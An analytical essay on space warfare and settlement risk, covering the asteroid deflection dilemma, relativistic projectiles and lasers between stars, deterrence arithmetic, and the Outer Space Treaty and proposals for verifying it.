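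The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a technology able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, a problem known as the deflection dilemma. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have found nearly all those that come close and know of none that will hit in the next hundred years. Misuse could therefore be a greater danger than natural impacts even if it were very unlikely. Crawford (2022), reviewing *Dark Skies*, accepts that misuse would almost certainly be the greater danger over the next few centuries if nobody can prevent anarchy between the planets.

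NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one. Before the test, Deudney wrote that success would demonstrate "a destructive capability vastly exceeding that of nuclear weapons". The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of almost 12 hours by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. But it changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change in speed would move an asteroid circling the Sun about 2,500 km along its path in ten years, less than half of Earth's radius.

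The test also showed why it is harder to steer an asteroid into Earth than away from it. Debris flying off Dimorphos added to the push, making the total about 3.6 times the push from the spacecraft alone. Because nobody knows the asteroid's exact mass, the figure could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9. A push twice as strong as expected would help a defender but make an attacker miss. Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a defender needs to make the asteroid only a few minutes early or late, while an attacker has to get its arrival right to within a few minutes after a journey of years.

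An attacker steering an asteroid toward a planet could correct its course along the way, but a defender could push it off course again in almost any direction. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, concludes that the defender would keep this advantage even in an arms race. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) The analysis also cites a RAND study that found that an asteroid attack would take months at best after the decision to launch it, and that the effects of large asteroids are too great to be useful for deterrence. A state that could move asteroids would almost certainly have nuclear weapons, which are faster and easier to aim.

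Settlement would make asteroid weapons somewhat more attractive, because Mars is nearer the asteroid belt than Earth and mining companies might move asteroids routinely. Globus doubts that mining would spread the ability to aim them, because he expects companies to process the rock where they find it and ship only the products. Milligan accepts that asteroids could be a serious threat for a time but suggests that the threat might pass as defences caught up. These are good reasons to think that governments would rarely choose asteroids. They apply less well to a group that wanted to kill everyone, although the Founders Pledge analysis argues that such a group would find biological weapons much cheaper.

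### Would anyone know who moved the asteroid?

Globus argues that a programme to protect Earth would track every large asteroid that comes near, so it would probably notice if one left its natural path. Identifying who moved it would be harder. Telescopes would have a good chance of seeing a powerful engine or a large impact, as they saw the long tail of debris from DART, but only if they were watching at the time. *Colder Wars*, an essay about war between star systems, points out that the asteroid's origin might not identify the attacker, who could use one from the victim's own system or take one from a third party. Investigators might learn only the year in which someone pushed the asteroid, whereas a nuclear missile's launch reveals who owns it.

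If astronomers find a redirected asteroid years before impact, Earth can deflect it first and identify the attacker later, which is necessary only for retaliation. The worst case is an asteroid whose changed path stays hidden until it is too late to deflect it. Globus worries that a spy inside the tracking organisation could falsify its records, and suggests having several independent organisations. Earth and Mars would each have good reason to run their own anyway, and they could find discrepancies by comparing catalogues, without having to trust each other's data.

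## Could mutual deterrence work between stars?

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 100,000 times as far away as Mars at its farthest. A message from Earth and its reply would take eight and a half years, compared with 45 minutes for Mars at that distance. Physics limits how fast a weapon could cross that gap, how much damage it would do and how much warning it would give. Whether anyone would want to fire one depends on the motives of societies that do not exist yet, which can only be guessed at.

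### Torres's argument for war

In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, a Nautilus article for general readers, Torres (2018) argues that settling the galaxy could make humanity's destruction more likely. Torres is a philosopher influenced by Deudney's *Dark Skies* and, like Deudney, expects people around different stars to diverge in body and culture. Eventually they might not understand each other's intentions, or might doubt that the others were conscious and feel no duty to spare them.

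Distance would also prevent societies around different stars from sharing a government. A signal takes about 20 years to reach Gliese 581, the farthest of the three nearby stars that Torres uses as examples. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take 82 years, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to return. Gottlieb cites an analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires which suggests that a government can control territory only if messages reach it within about three months. A signal to even the nearest star would take 17 times that long.

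Torres argues that deterrence could not replace a government, because a victim could not tell which of the galaxy's billions of species had attacked it, and because new weapons often appear before the defences against them. A society that could not rely on deterrence would have a reason to strike first, even if it wished its neighbours no harm.

John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), published on Philosophical Disquisitions, reduces Torres's argument to two premises: avoiding a catastrophic war between stars requires an institution that can keep order, and nobody could build one. These premises imply that nobody can rule out such a war, but not that war is likely, although Danaher notes that Torres sometimes seems to claim this too. Torres wants to judge each choice by its worst possible outcome, so the mere possibility of war is enough to count against expanding into space. But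 staying on Earth also has terrible possible outcomes, including extinction.

The first premise is also doubtful. Earth has no world government, yet its nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war for 77 years. Torres answers that neither trade nor shared democracy is guaranteed to keep the peace between stars. That is true, but again it shows only that war is possible.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that, given enough independent societies, one will almost certainly set off something that destroys the whole galaxy. If a million societies each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument requires a disaster that can spread from star to star.

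One candidate weapon is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light. Deterrence would not stop someone willing to die in it. Physicists do not know whether it can happen. Lukas, replying on an online forum, adds that something can be possible in principle but impossible to cause. For example, physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kg, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg.

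### What would they fight over?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argued that nobody needs to conquer a settled star for its energy while others are free. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so at least a billion would remain even if settlers had taken 99 percent of them. Defenders who were losing could also destroy whatever the invaders had come for. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could do so much more easily by radio.

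Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely. Hobbes, on whom Torres relies, gave three motives for violence: competition for resources, fear, and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Societies 200 light-years apart would not compete for resources and would rarely hear of each other's reputations. Fear is harder to dismiss, because a neighbour that wants nothing from you could still build a weapon that could kill you.

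Ćirković expects our distant descendants to have lost the aggression that evolution gave us. This is as speculative as Torres's prediction of endless suspicion, and it leaves part of the argument unanswered, because a peaceful society could still attack out of fear.

Ćirković's objection to galaxy-destroying weapons is stronger. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. No known process could do this, and the stars would take tens of millions of years to scatter. But an attacker would not have to scatter the stars to kill the people living around them.

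Ćirković also complains that Torres treats every kind of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, years or decades between nearby stars, and millions of years between galaxies. He considers delays of decades manageable, especially for people with much longer lives, and thinks that only delays of thousands of years would have some of the effects Torres fears. If the limit Gottlieb cites is right, though, common government fails even at the first star people settle.

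### Projectiles near the speed of light

Any ship that can reach another star within a human lifetime can also be used as a weapon. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War to civilisations around different stars and argues that the same lessons hold between a home world and its colonies.

A moving object's kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

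m is its mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At half the speed of light, γ is about 1.155, so one tonne carries some 3,300 megatons. Two tonnes would match all the world's nuclear weapons, which Korhonen puts at 6,500 megatons.

If the target is a distance L away, light from the launch arrives after L/c and the projectile after L/v. The warning is the difference:

(L/c)(c/v − 1).

A target that doesn't detect the launch gets far less warning. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of an approaching probe at 10 to 20 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The last column uses the upper figure, which is about as far away as Uranus.

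| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per tonne | Warning if the target sees a launch ten light-years away | Warning if it first sees the projectile near Uranus's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 110 megatons | 90 years | 25 hours |
| 50% | 3,300 megatons | 10 years | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | 28,000 megatons | 1.1 years | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 131,000 megatons | 37 days | Under 2 minutes |

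The attacker has to supply all this energy. Launching one tonne at 99 percent of the speed of light would take nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. Matching the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would take about 30,000 tonnes at half the speed of light. No society today comes close to being able to do this, but one that could send large ships to other stars might.

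### Could the victim retaliate?

Even 37 days' notice would give a society that saw the launch plenty of time to fire back, but a society living on a single planet might have no time to do so if it missed the launch.

According to Korhonen, an attacker must do four things for a first strike to succeed: identify the right targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and escape punishment by anyone else. An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each step still has an 18.5 percent chance of suffering retaliation, if the steps are independent. Korhonen thinks this would make attackers cautious.

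This might not be enough to deter an attack. In the first-strike model, with damage of 100 and a fixed cost of 1, a prize of only 24 would justify attacking at those odds. An attacker that expects to lose 100 in a rival's attack should strike first once it thinks that attack is about 20 percent likely. Secure retaliation requires much worse odds for the attacker, which the victim could create by spreading out its weapons. If the victim has weapons on 1,000 separate habitats, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is about 0.004 percent.

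Old information makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker ten light-years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and a projectile at half the speed of light takes another 20 years to arrive. That gives the target 30 years to build habitats the attacker has never seen. Survivors could also rebuild. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 people could become seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1 percent annual growth. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still short for an attacker that wants permanent safety.

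Retaliation would come late, however. If the victim fires on impact and its weapons also travel at half the speed of light, the attacker is hit 20 years after its victim. A government that discounted the future by 3 percent a year would count that damage at about 55 percent of its full value. The attacker's leaders might expect to be dead by then, or might use the time to evacuate their people. Longer lives would make the threat more effective, as long as people who expected to live for centuries cared about their later years.

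*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests hiding a fleet in deep space that would listen for a regular signal from home and attack if it stopped. As with the Soviet Perimeter system, which worked similarly, a broken transmitter could start a war. A correction sent to a fleet one light-year away would take a year to arrive.

Gwern's other suggestion is to keep projectiles flying towards a rival on courses that just miss, and redirect them to hit if the rival attacks. This would badly undermine crisis stability, because the rival would see a constant stream of weapons that needed only a small course correction to hit it.

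### Who fired, and who would hear a threat?

Identifying the attacker would probably be easiest early in interstellar expansion, when few systems would be settled. Fewer than a dozen star systems lie within ten light-years of the Sun, but the number grows with the cube of the distance, so roughly a thousand times as many lie within a hundred light-years. Torres's figure of billions of suspects applies to a fully settled galaxy.

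The launch might also give the attacker away. A laser pushing a projectile towards its target would have to point almost straight at the target, and some of its light would arrive before the projectile. A rocket would be harder to trace, because its exhaust would point the other way. The attacker could also hide its identity by launching from an empty star system.

Korhonen adds that other societies might witness an unprovoked attack and decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone. These witnesses would most likely be related to the attacker or the victim, such as other colonies from the same home world. This could deter an attack even if the victim had no weapons left. But it assumes that witnesses would punish the attacker, when they might instead hide or attack the wrong neighbour.

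Cold War brinkmanship, as Schelling described it, depended on each side seeing the other's moves and backing down in time. Between stars ten light-years apart, a demand and its answer would take 20 years. Deterrence would therefore have to rest on a policy announced long in advance, and the rival could never be sure that the policy was still in force.

Slow communication would also remove some dangers. Nobody would have to decide within minutes whether a radar signal was real, and Korhonen points out that retaliatory forces would not need to be on constant alert. An attacker could even call off a strike, provided the projectile can still steer away. The message must overtake the projectile before it arrives, so the time left to send it is the same as the warning time in the table. That is ten years for a projectile at half the speed of light and 37 days for one at 99 percent.

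### Gwern's case for the attacker

Gwern thinks first strikes between stars are almost guaranteed. First strikes were tempting early in the Cold War because attacks could come from many places at once, each could be devastating, nobody could stop them, and the victim might see them too late to respond. Gwern argues that all four conditions apply more strongly in space. An attacker could approach from any direction, and shattering a huge projectile would leave the same mass heading for the target at the same speed.

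The energy required limits the more extreme scenarios. Gwern imagines a moon travelling at close to the speed of light, but accelerating a moon like Neptune's Triton to just half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years. Accelerating something the size of Halley's Comet to the same speed would take about two hours of that output, a vast amount of energy but not an absurd one for a society that had surrounded its star with solar collectors.

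Gwern also gives several reasons to expect the defender to win. Telescopes can detect ships from very far away, and a planet can have thicker armour, bigger lasers and oceans to absorb waste heat. But an attacking asteroid could carry lasers too, and would only need to hold out until impact. The essay calls the balance unclear, but its confident conclusion depends on assuming that the attacker has the advantage.

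### Millidge's case for the defender

The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025. According to Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, each controlled by a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars. Invaders would have to slow down on arrival, which would make them easy to see. Projectiles would not need to slow down, but the defender would only have to push them off course.

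The push needed to deflect a projectile can be very small. A projectile one light-year away, travelling at half the speed of light towards the centre of the Earth, would miss if its sideways speed changed by about 10 cm per second. If the defender waited until the projectile was as close as Uranus, the change would have to be about 320 metres per second. The projectile could steer back, but only until it ran out of fuel.

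*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, argues that deflecting a projectile takes more energy than the essay suggests. It estimates that changing the speed of a million-tonne projectile by 25 metres per second would take about 10^20 joules. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 percent of the speed of light would take about 10^26 joules, so a defender that sees it coming would still need only about a millionth of the attacker's energy.

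### How far can a laser reach?

A laser beam gives no warning, because nothing can arrive ahead of it. It also spreads out as it travels, an effect called diffraction. The radius of the spot it makes is about

r = 1.22λL/D,

where λ is the light's wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror or array that sends it. The table assumes infrared light with a wavelength of one thousandth of a millimetre.

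| Distance | Array needed for a spot 100 km in radius | Spot radius from a 1,000 km array | Age of the aim when the beam arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 light-years | 1,150 km | 115 km | 20 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 115,000 km | 11,500 km | 2,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 290 million km | 29 million km | 5 million years |

According to the review, Millidge relied on arrays about 1,000 km wide to hit targets a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. Those arrays are too small, because hitting such targets in Andromeda would require an array about twice as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The review overestimates the required size, giving a figure several hundred times larger than that.

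The mistake matters less for planets than for small targets. Wiblin describes a galaxy's combined lasers delivering 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds (not the "few microseconds" he gives). Even if that power were spread over a spot 29 million km in radius, it would be 28 billion times as bright as sunlight. The Earth would not survive, and its orbit is predictable enough for the attacker to know where to aim.

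Between neighbouring stars, arrays of the size Millidge had in mind would be large enough, so the defender would have to rely on moving. If a habitat unpredictably changed its speed by one metre per second, it could be about 630,000 km from its expected position after 20 years. Covering that area with a spot 100 km in radius would take about 40 million shots. The habitat would not have to hide its heat, because the attacker would see only where it used to be.

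Lukas gives the same argument for expecting defence to be easier, but says only that the chance of attackers having the advantage is below 50 percent. Millidge accepts that attackers and defenders would be much more evenly matched between nearby stars than between galaxies.

### Hostages on planets

A society with large populations on planets and weapons on many moving habitats would fit the conditions for mutually assured destruction well. Its planets could not move out of the way of an attack, so the people on them would be exposed to retaliation, while its weapons would be as hard to find as submarines. Two such societies could deter each other if they could also identify an attacker and cared about damage decades in the future.

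A young colony would be much less secure, because a single attack on its only planet might destroy both its people and its weapons. Wiblin notes that humanity is in this position now, but thinks humanity could probably place backups of its civilisation on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. As with a young settlement on Mars, a neighbour that feared the colony's future power would have a reason to attack before the colony spread out.

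A society that lived entirely in moving habitats would have few fixed targets for an enemy to threaten. If attacks on it nearly always failed, it would be safe without threatening to retaliate, and peace would no longer depend on mutual destruction. Millidge expects a stable division in which each civilisation keeps the galaxy it settled first.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. That would make the first wave of settlement much more important. The paper also estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Rivals on Earth would then have a strong reason to race for the stars, or to stop each other from launching, while they could still hit each other with missiles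 within half an hour.

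## Can arms control keep pace with expansion into space?

The main law on weapons in space is the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967. According to GCSP (2026), a security policy institute in Geneva, it has 118 members, including all nine nuclear powers. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it allows most other weapons there and provides no way to check what a satellite is carrying.

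### What the law forbids

Article IV of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, reprinted by the U.S. Department of State, contains the arms control rules. Members promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. They also promise to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, with no military bases, weapons tests or military manoeuvres. Military personnel may still go there to do scientific research.

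The peaceful-purposes rule applies to the Moon and planets but not to the space between them. A space station armed only with conventional weapons is therefore legal, but a base on the Moon with the same weapons would not be.

| Activity | Under the space treaties | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firing a nuclear missile through space | Not banned | The missile only passes through |
| Keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit, on the Moon or in deep space | Banned | Article IV |
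| Building a nuclear-armed satellite and storing it on Earth | Not banned | The ban starts when the weapon goes into space |
| Keeping a conventional weapon in orbit | Not banned | Article IV covers only weapons of mass destruction there |
| Testing any weapon on the Moon or Mars | Banned | Article IV |
| Setting off a nuclear explosion in space | Banned for members of the 1963 test ban | The ban covers every nuclear explosion there |
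| Moving an asteroid that could be aimed at a planet | Unclear | The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction |

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, "weapons of mass destruction" usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Even if the German reports about Russia's Sputnik-S are right, the satellite breaks no treaty while it stays in storage. The Soviet Union found another loophole in the 1960s with its orbital bombardment system. American officials held that a warhead designed to come down before completing an orbit was not "in orbit" under the treaty.

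Nuclear weapons would have done the most harm to crisis stability in low orbit, so banning them there was clearly useful. But the treaty also bans them on the Moon and in deep space, where an attack would take days to arrive. This has mattered very little so far, because submarines protect a retaliatory force better, but it could matter a lot to a settlement on Mars. The settlers could not legally keep missiles on Mars or in orbit around the Sun, while governments on Earth could keep thousands of warheads at home and fire them through space. A Martian government that feared Earth would probably not accept this for long.

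The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. It has no exception for peaceful ones, so it also ruled out Project Orion's bomb-powered spaceships. China, France and North Korea never joined.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than the Outer Space Treaty. It bans any threat or use of force on the Moon and any use of the Moon to threaten the Earth or a spacecraft. The same rules apply to the rest of the solar system. But fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not. A major reason is that the agreement describes the Moon's resources as "the common heritage of mankind" and calls for an international system for sharing the benefits of mining them.

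### Why the superpowers agreed

In 1957 the United States proposed international inspection of objects sent into space. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, refused. Between 1960 and 1962 the Soviets said they would accept limits on military uses of space only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles.

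The U.S. Department of State dates the change in the Soviet position to the test ban. In September 1963, a few weeks after its signing, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko dropped the demand about bases and offered to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously the following month. The United States agreed without provisions for verification because it thought it could track launches and objects in orbit well enough. Both sides proposed treaties in June 1966. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the Soviet draft's wider scope, which included all of space.

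Neither side was giving up much, since each could already hit the other from the ground and the sea. The Space Review adds that the United States wanted its reconnaissance satellites to pass freely over the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet Union was falling behind in the space race and had reason to play down any confrontation there. Public anger over fallout helped bring about the test ban, and explosions in space also endangered both countries' astronauts and satellites.

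These conditions are much weaker today. The United States wants interceptors in orbit, and Russia is looking for ways to take away the satellites that American military power depends on, according to Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* (Kovac, 2026).

### Rival proposals at the United Nations

In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty, revised in 2014, that would ban placing any weapon in space and using force against objects there. Modern Diplomacy's *Facing Current Threats to Space Security* (2026) reports that talks have stalled over verification, the definition of a space weapon and how much to prohibit. The United States has objected that the draft has no means of verification and would allow states to keep ground-based anti-satellite missiles, like the one China tested in 2007.

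The United States took a different approach in April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its own satellites. It promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other countries have since made the same pledge. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to join them, with Russia and China voting against. The pledge is easy to check because anyone with a good radar can see the debris. However, it does not stop a country from owning such missiles, firing them in a war or testing weapons that make no debris.

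Each side has proposed the rule that would restrict its own weapons least. The Russian and Chinese treaty would ban American interceptors in orbit but not Chinese missiles on the ground. The American pledge would restrict those missiles but not the interceptors, and the United States had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite. An agreement covering both kinds of weapon would be fairer, but neither side seems willing to accept the limits on its own weapons.

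In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, and China abstained. The treaty allows states to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, but the draft would also have called on them not to. Russia argued that the council should call for a ban on all weapons in space, and its own draft failed the following month by seven votes to seven. The veto did not weaken the treaty legally, but it is odd that Russia blocked a resolution reaffirming a ban it says it follows.

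Diplomacy over space weapons has gone badly in 2026. CNA's *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'* (2026) reports that the US Space Force confirmed in September, for the first time, that it had put weapons into orbit. China's disarmament envoy, Li Chijiang, told the UN in October that this was an extremely dangerous signal and that voluntary rules had failed to keep weapons out of space, Xinhua reported. The same day, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Russia was again asking UN members for legal commitments not to place any weapons in space.

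On 5 December the commander of American forces in the Pacific said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) describes the Chinese weapon as one for missile defence and adds that the US Air Force secretary confirmed American weapons testing in space. If the weapons were conventional, none of this broke the Outer Space Treaty. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026) reports that a second year of UN talks in Geneva has just ended after achieving very little. Jessica West, a Canadian researcher, said that the rivals seemed to be living in two different worlds.

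### Finding a warhead in orbit

Cardellini Leipertz points out in *The Verification Gap in the Space–Nuclear Nexus* that neither the drafters of the test ban nor those of Article IV planned for verification. This hardly matters for the test ban, because a nuclear explosion in space is very difficult to hide, but a warhead inside a satellite is much easier to conceal.

In the 1960s, the United States planned to inspect satellites at close range, possibly with detectors for nuclear material, under a project called Program 922 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The project lost its funding as the Vietnam War strained the budget, and it never flew. The number of satellites to inspect has grown from 24 in 1962 to about 15,800 working ones today, among more than 48,600 tracked objects.

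Two recent proposals involve detecting neutrons. One, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025), relies on the fast protons that constantly hit anything in space. These protons knock neutrons loose when they strike heavy atoms such as uranium, and a detector could check for the excess neutrons.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) instead proposes firing a beam of high-energy photons at the satellite. The photons would split some of the uranium or plutonium atoms in a warhead, releasing neutrons. In simulations of all 7,852 Starlink satellites, 20 to 70 inspection craft could visit every satellite in five years and have a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead. Each craft would visit a new satellite every 5 to 16 days. Over those five years, the beam would add about 1 percent or less to the radiation that a satellite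 receives from its surroundings.

This result is impressive, but it comes only from a simulation. A warhead might also orbit for years before inspectors reached it, and an attacker could launch one just after they had passed. If the test wrongly flagged one satellite in a thousand, a full survey would produce about eight false alarms. Some would be hard to resolve, because the treaty allows nuclear reactors in orbit and the Soviet Union launched more than 30 of them, fuelled with highly enriched uranium.

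The larger problem is that a craft that can approach any satellite and fire a beam at it is very close to what the inspections are meant to prevent. Russia and the United States are each unlikely to let the other's craft do this to their military satellites. An international team might be acceptable to both, but it would still learn a lot about secret satellites.

### Inspecting before launch

Checking a satellite on the ground would be easier. Russia made only 17 launches in 2025, so inspectors could have attended all of them. A detector can work from outside the casing, so they would not need to see the satellite's design. But highly enriched uranium gives off so little radiation that they might need a beam on the ground too. Infrared satellites would detect any launch inspectors missed.

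In *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, Cotterell (2026) suggests extending nuclear safeguards to material on board spacecraft before launch. A November 2026 report by three security institutes, which Cotterell summarises, calls verification "feasible" and recommends joint tests of detectors and rules for handling disputed evidence. One of the institutes, the Secure World Foundation, doubts that governments could achieve this by renegotiating the treaty. That seems right, since reopening it would give every member a chance to demand other changes. A United Nations document on verification points out that research on methods can begin before a treaty is agreed.

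Cotterell suggests that the United States, Russia and China could discuss inspections in the nuclear dialogue they agreed to in Shenzhen. Russia could show that the reports about Sputnik-S are wrong by inviting inspectors to its next military satellite launch. It would probably want the same access to American launches.

### Telling a weapon from a tug

Radiation detectors would not help with conventional weapons, or with a space tug that could move a working satellite as easily as a dead one. Inspectors could not tell from the hardware what its owner intends to do, so a ban on "weapons" would either leave tugs unrestricted or outlaw a useful industry.

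Rules about behaviour are more promising. States could agree to announce close approaches in advance and make them slowly, and anyone with good tracking could check that they did. A craft that covers the last 100 km to its target at one metre per second takes about 28 hours, which gives the other side time to move away or complain. At 100 metres per second, it takes 17 minutes. A government starting a war would break the rule, but the breach would at least be a warning.

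Governments could also say more about what they launch. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty asks members to report the nature, location and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which lets them withhold a lot. *Building trust in space through greater transparency* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes a UN consultation in Vienna on making Article XI more useful.

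### Watching the space beyond high orbit

Tracking objects gets much harder farther from Earth. The Moon is about 11 times as far from the ground as the high orbits used by communications satellites. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the same object returns an echo about 13,000 times weaker from the Moon's distance. Reflected sunlight is only about 115 times fainter, which makes telescopes the better tool, but they have to search a far larger volume. Stationing some of them near the Moon would help.

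Every spacecraft now in deep space was launched from Earth, so a country that records each launch knows roughly what to look for. Tracking launches from Earth would stop working once settlers could build spacecraft elsewhere, because a weapon assembled on Mars would never go through a launch site on Earth where it could be inspected.

Nuclear material might stay under control for longer, because enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant and a young settlement would have more urgent things to build. Until it built an enrichment plant, Earth's governments could limit its nuclear weapons by tracking the fuel they sent. The settlers would have to accept inspections of their reactors, as most countries do today.

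Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives members the right to visit each other's stations on the Moon and planets, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice. There is no such right for satellites in orbit. Requiring notice is sensible because a visitor could accidentally break an air seal, but it also gives the hosts time to move whatever they don't want visitors to see.

### Companies and settlements that never signed

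Companies cannot join the Outer Space Treaty, so Article VI makes states responsible for them. A government must authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space. This works reasonably well when the government wants to supervise. But about 75 UN members have not joined the treaty, and a company could move to one of them, much as shipowners register ships wherever the rules are loosest. The company would still need a launch site, and nearly all of those are in member states.

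Commercial satellites are a harder case because governments may want to use their own companies' satellites in a war. Li called for more study of this problem. Treating every company that helps an army as a combatant would put a great many satellites at risk.

The country that founded a settlement would at first be responsible for it. If the settlement became independent, it could probably choose whether to keep that country's treaties, as many former colonies did on Earth. Even a member can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice, less than half the 26 months between good opportunities to fly to Mars. Settlers would have little reason to stay in a treaty that kept Mars disarmed while Earth remained armed.

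### Renouncing settlement

Deudney proposes creating no such settlements for at least several centuries. *An Inflection Point for Space* (Perkovich, 2022) describes his larger programme, which includes dismantling all nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, banning orbital weapons that attack other objects in orbit, and giving up very large orbital structures. The major powers would jointly watch for dangerous asteroids and promise not to develop ways of moving them unilaterally.

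In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) argues for mutual restraints that gradually become more binding, along with fewer and slower weapons, rather than a world state. Slower weapons would help in a crisis by allowing more time. A bomber takes almost nine hours to fly from Washington to Moscow, while a missile takes half an hour. But the missiles on submarines are also ballistic, and they are the hardest to destroy in a first strike. Replacing them with bombers on runways could make a surprise attack more tempting, so submarines would at least need to carry slower, non-ballistic missiles.

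The interview also mentions an idea from Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power*, that a global agency could hold part of each country's launch codes. A government could then not start a nuclear war alone, but it also could not be sure of retaliating. In the first-strike example, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of disarming its rival needed a prize of 910. If the attacker thought there was only an even chance that the agency would release the rival's codes, a prize of 460 would be enough.

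Perkovich thinks Deudney gives too little credit to nuclear deterrence, which may have prevented wars between the major powers. He also doubts that governments and billionaires will restrain themselves. If a ban on settlement had a 1 percent chance of being broken each year, it would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting 300 years. A breach would be easy to see and slow to become dangerous, because building a self-sufficient settlement would take many decades and a huge number of launches. The other powers would have time to respond with sanctions, but if those failed, they would have to stop the rockets by force.

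A coalition able to stop any launch to Mars could also abuse that power. It could stop other launches, and might decide that a rival's space station counted as a settlement. Deudney himself warns that a state able to control access to orbit would effectively rule the Earth.

### A federation of worlds

Crawford instead proposes a federation that settlements would join from the start. The early steps would be modest, with stronger UN oversight built on the Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement, and perhaps a UN space agency. The eventual aim is a federal world government that divides power between levels so that none can take complete control.

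Deudney considers this impractical and points to failed attempts to federate the British Empire. The plan also requires a world government on Earth before settlements become independent, and Crawford accepts that people do not yet have the shared identity to support one. He hopes space exploration will help create that identity.

Dividing representation between Earth and its settlements would be difficult. If a parliament's 1,000 seats were divided by population, a million settlers would get about an eighth of a seat. If each world had equal weight, they could block eight billion people. The United States handles a milder version of this problem with two chambers, but that did not prevent a civil war 72 years after its constitution took effect.

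In a federation, courts would settle most disputes, and federal forces would deal with a rebellion. If all those forces were on Earth, Martians would be at the mercy of an electorate that barely noticed them, but if Mars had forces of its own, it could use them to secede. The risk of abuse is probably smaller than under the other two plans because the settlers would have votes and rights, but these would give little protection if Earth could cut off their supplies.

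### A single authority with the power to enforce peace

A more drastic plan would give one authority enough force to defeat any state or settlement that attacked another. If it worked, nobody would need to threaten retaliation. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement, in which an international agency would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and no country could veto punishment for violators. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union, which had none, rejected the plan.

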